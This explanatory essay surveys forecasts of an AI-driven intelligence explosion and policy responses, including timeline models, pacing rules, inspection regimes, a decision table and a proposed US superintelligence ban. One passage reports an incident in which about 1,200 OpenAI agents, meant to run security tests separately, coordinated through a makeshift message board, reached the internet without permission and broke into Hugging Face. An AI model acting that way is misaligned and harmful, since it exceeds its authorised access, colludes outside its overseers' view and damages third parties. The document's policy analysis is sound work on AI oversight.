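| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 both men moved their dates about a year and a half closer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to coding agents improving faster than expected. It estimates that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete is doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as previously thought.

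In August they added a simpler way to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with u, the number of times faster that AI makes coding today. They assume that the gain, u − 1, doubles every D months. Kokotajlo thinks the company would reach that point when u is 20, so the wait is

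$\text{months} = D \log_2\!\left(\dfrac{20 - 1}{u - 1}\right)$

His best guesses are that u is 2 and D is 5, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that D is about 3.5, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value of u, and that value gives 44 months, or spring 2030. So the forecast shifts by about two years depending on how useful AI is to programmers today, which people could measure much better.

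The team also checks its story against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story. By August they put it at 70 to 90 percent. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the comparison. In one of those, they had expected a score of 85 percent on a popular coding test, but the best model got only 74.5 percent.

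Their worst misses were about politics and competition. China has not merged its AI companies' projects, although it does in the story, and a survey they had used to predict public interest in AI showed no increase. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the leading American companies were within two months of one another. A government that had prepared for one dominant company would have prepared for the wrong problem, even if the story's dates proved right.

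### Slowing down or getting ready

In July 2026 the same team moved from prediction to advice. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, tell a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Later that month more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four rules that one country could adopt on its own:

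- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- Companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
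- Independent assessors estimate the risk that each company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

Lifland and colleagues like the last rule best in theory. If three companies each stayed at its limit of a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month for 17 months, the combined risk would be about 40 percent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this. In their illustrative example, the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 40 percent is the lowest America could reach while staying ahead of China. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that figure from tests and long experience of aircraft, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Estimates of its risk are therefore subjective, and a hostile government could use them to punish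 a company it disliked.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, focus more on the decisions people would face during an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. They list "grand challenges" that could arrive in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who no longer need human soldiers or officials, a race to claim resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration.

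MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can be left until better AI can help, but others need attention now because an early decision may be nearly impossible to reverse. If a small group uses AI to seize power, for example, it will also control the AI that might have advised everyone else. They therefore recommend starting now on safeguards against concentrated power and on basic rules for space and digital minds. They also want officials to have early access to AI that helps people reason and make decisions.

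Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments. The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they supervise AI systems used only internally. Independent inspectors could test those systems before companies use them, or work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

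The second priority is to develop ways to steer an explosion. These include conditions a company must meet before expanding automated research, ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. The third is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools that let courts and citizens challenge unlawful uses of AI by governments. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an explosion would outpace normal lawmaking.

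### Decades of adaptation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will suddenly remake the world. They describe today's AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

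Their prediction rests on the difference between inventing a method and changing society with it. Developers must first turn a model into products, then people must try them, and finally organisations must rearrange their work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners who swapped their steam engines for electric generators gained little at first. It took them forty years to work out that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and reorganise the building around an assembly line.

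He also argues that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. By Thorstad's bottleneck formula, an AI that made coding 20 times faster would make the whole job only about 1.5 times faster if the other two-thirds took as long as before. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could therefore both be right about coding and still expect very different things from AI research, because they disagree about how soon AI will take over the deciding and checking.

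Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reduce their uncertainty by collecting evidence about how people use AI and how it fails, and to make society resilient enough to absorb damage and recover. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to those companies' failures. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan advised researchers to learn skills that complement AI and to put far more effort into evaluating it. He suggested that perhaps half the papers at a major AI conference should be about evaluation.

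Narayanan gave that talk in Seoul on the day Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040*. He said he took recursive self-improvement seriously but was not worried about it. The phrase can mean a program that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". It can also mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expected AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the results, and he thought it was far from making the creative leaps of great scientists. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem two months later, which already makes the latter judgment look doubtful for mathematics, though computers can check results more easily there than in any other field.

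The argument from slow adoption has a bigger gap. An intelligence explosion would require only a few AI companies to reorganise their work, and these companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. Some dangers can also arise before the rest of society adopts AI widely. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

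### What each plan costs if it is wrong

If no explosion is coming, a pause delays medicines and other useful products for no good reason. Lifland and colleagues think even sceptics might accept the nine-month rule, because old models would be nearly as good as new ones if AI research were speeding up only slowly. But by Kokotajlo's own estimates, programmers limited to nine-month-old models would already lose about a third of their current speed, whether or not an explosion followed. If AI makes coding twice as fast now and the gain doubles every five months, models from nine months ago made it only about 1.3 times as fast.

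Reporting requirements are much less burdensome. They would take up some of companies' staff time and perhaps expose a few trade secrets, but they would produce useful information even if AI progress slowed. Chan and colleagues' stronger measures carry more risk. The group warns that a government could use badly designed controls to hold back every company except a favourite.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's plan mostly takes scholars' and officials' time. But rules written before people understand a technology can stay in force after their mistakes are discovered. A treaty on digital minds, for example, might give rights to programs that feel nothing, or deny them to programs that feel.

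If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, resilience measures may come too late. Resilience is also useful in an intelligence explosion, but hospitals, courts and power companies that expect to adapt over twenty years will not be ready in two. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine.

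The planners also differ in how easily evidence could change their minds. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published revised dates several times this year, and if the gain from AI coding stopped doubling, their method would automatically give later dates. Chan and colleagues ask companies for figures that could undermine their own case, such as how much experiments limit the pace of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on an estimate that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of human researchers. Their case would be much weaker if that growth stalled before AI could do most research, or if laboratories could not run experiments fast enough to use the extra work.

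Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. His team is running a test that could help show whether one is near. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved in work they have not yet published. Those people then judge the agents' work. If the agents regularly matched them, it would be much harder to argue that AI lacks the judgment to improve itself.

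In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that a very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that companies should be more open, that governments need to be able to track AI development, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Despite their different forecasts, they therefore agree on much of Chan and colleagues' first priority.

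### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has one of the longest records of any technology forecaster. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct, a success rate of 86 percent. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of his predictions for that year even weakly true. They accepted only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 and judged about two-thirds false.

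The gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' is a reason to be cautious about the grades Kokotajlo's team gives itself. Some of Kurzweil's failures also support Narayanan's argument. In 1999, for example, Kurzweil expected people to produce most text by dictation within ten years. The software existed by 2009, but most people still typed.

More recently, most forecasters have underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Experienced forecasters with excellent records on other subjects did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The experienced forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but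 by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but it reached 94 percent in September.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that progress would stall, but weaker evidence for an explosion, because revenue and test scores can rise quickly without AI doing the research that raises them. Eighteen months is also a short period, and a forecaster who always guesses high will look accurate whenever growth is fast.

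Some bold predictions were wrong only about the date. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person's 60 percent forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did that year, but OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026. Someone who had prepared by the end of 2025 for AI that could do such mathematics would have been ready nine months early.

### Why people read the same evidence differently

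Fisher and Severini divide people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it will. They think three mostly non-technical questions separate the two sides: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress speeds up, stays steady or slows down.

The question about biology hardly matters here, since all these planners accept that machines can do intellectual work, but the other two matter a great deal. For example, Kokotajlo and Narayanan can both accept Anthropic's figures for the share of its code that AI writes and still draw different conclusions. Kokotajlo compares them with figures from a few months earlier and extends the trend for another year or two, while Narayanan compares them with a century of factories, computers and cash machines and sees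 an early stage of a long reorganisation.

Forecasters have made mistakes both by assuming that growth will continue and by assuming that it will level off. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams took the growth of coal mining as his model in 1904, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but it has reached 92 percent in the United States. Both men chose a curve first, and that choice largely determined their forecasts.

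Temperament probably plays some part too. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his fears about AI partly to being "mildly depressed". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Neither remark is evidence of who is right.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at leading AI companies found explosive growth more plausible than academics did. That could be because they see better models earlier, or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to join such companies.

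The 25 interviewees do not represent the whole field, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through papers about self-improving AI and asked others to recommend colleagues. Fisher and Severini raise the same objection to surveys about the arrival of human-level AI, since people who take the idea seriously are more likely to answer. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how common their views are. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep more of their best research AI to themselves, mainly to protect their lead and because computing power is scarce. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on AI, but almost all favoured more transparency.

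Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that science cannot settle any of the three questions. Anyone can check whether progress accelerated last year, and Kokotajlo's team has made such checks routine, even though nobody can prove that progress will accelerate for a century.

### A choice under uncertainty

Suppose an official can pay for only one of three measures. All the values here are illustrative. Equipment for pausing automated research is worth 10 if an explosion comes and nothing if it doesn't. A twenty-year retraining programme is worth 4 if no explosion comes and nothing if one does. Independent inspection of AI companies is worth 3.5 either way. If p is the probability of an explosion, the average values are 10p, 4(1 − p) and 3.5:

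| Chance of an explosion | Pausing equipment | Retraining | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | **3.8** | 3.5 |
| 12.5% | 1.25 | **3.5** | **3.5** |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 | **3.5** |
| 35% | **3.5** | 2.6 | **3.5** |
| 50% | **5.0** | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Inspection is the best choice when the probability is between 12.5 and 35 percent, although it would never be the best choice if the official knew what would happen. Without inspection, officials would choose retraining below about 29 percent and the equipment above it, so one who put the probability at 15 percent would disagree with one who put it at 30 percent. With inspection available, both can vote for it without agreeing on the probability.

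The result depends on the values as well as the probability. If the pausing equipment might prevent human extinction, and the official valued that at 1,000 instead of 10, the equipment would be the best choice at any probability above about 0.4 percent. So people who accept the same odds can choose different plans, and an official should ask how likely the equipment is to work before giving it such a high value.

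The official may do better by preparing two measures and waiting for a sign before choosing. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 25 percent. If a perfectly reliable sign came in time, the official would choose the equipment when it was needed and retraining when it wasn't, for an average of 5.5. If the sign were right only 80 percent of the time in either case, the average would be 4.4, which is still better than 3.5. Below about 64 percent, inspection would be the better choice. And if the sign came too late to set up the equipment, waiting would be worth only 3. (These figures leave out the cost of preparing both measures.)

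A plan tied to a date lacks this advantage. Someone who set a deadline by Kokotajlo's median would have chosen 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2030 in January 2026, and roughly mid-2029 by April 2026. If the deadline is too early, the money runs out or people stop listening before the event, and if it is too late, the preparations are unfinished when the event happens.

A plan tied to a sign can work even if the forecast is wrong. If a law had required inspectors to be stationed at a company once AI was completing a quarter of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, they would have been at Anthropic by August 2026. Such a law should set its first threshold low and attach a response that causes little disruption, because Li and colleagues calculate that an intelligence explosion could be well under way before outsiders could prove that progress was accelerating.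 More disruptive responses, such as a pause, could wait for stronger signs.

Someone also has to be able to observe the sign. Companies currently define and publish most of these measurements themselves, so a company that wanted to avoid inspection could decide that its supervision was no longer merely "high-level". Any plan of this kind would therefore first need the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues recommend.

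### Self-improvement in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

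The bill makes sense for someone who thinks superintelligence is both close and likely to be disastrous. If that person is wrong, the bill would be a very serious mistake, and the list of precursor traits makes it worse. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason, makes this objection in its title. An American ban would also do less good if other countries went ahead, which is why *AI 2040* begins with an agreement between America and China.

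In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion and leave companies free to sell AI for most other purposes, but it would be hard to define. A ban on any AI that helps to build better AI would cover much of the programming that AI companies do now. If the ban covered only AI that builds its successor with no human help, companies could easily avoid it by keeping one engineer involved. The nine-month rule is one possible compromise, because an inspector can check when a model finished training more easily than how much it contributed to a discovery.

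The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, released another statement on November 18, 2026. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have shared one forecast. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

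The organisers also criticised Anthropic for its February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The company had promised to stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This plan specified a sign that would trigger a pause, but nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it.
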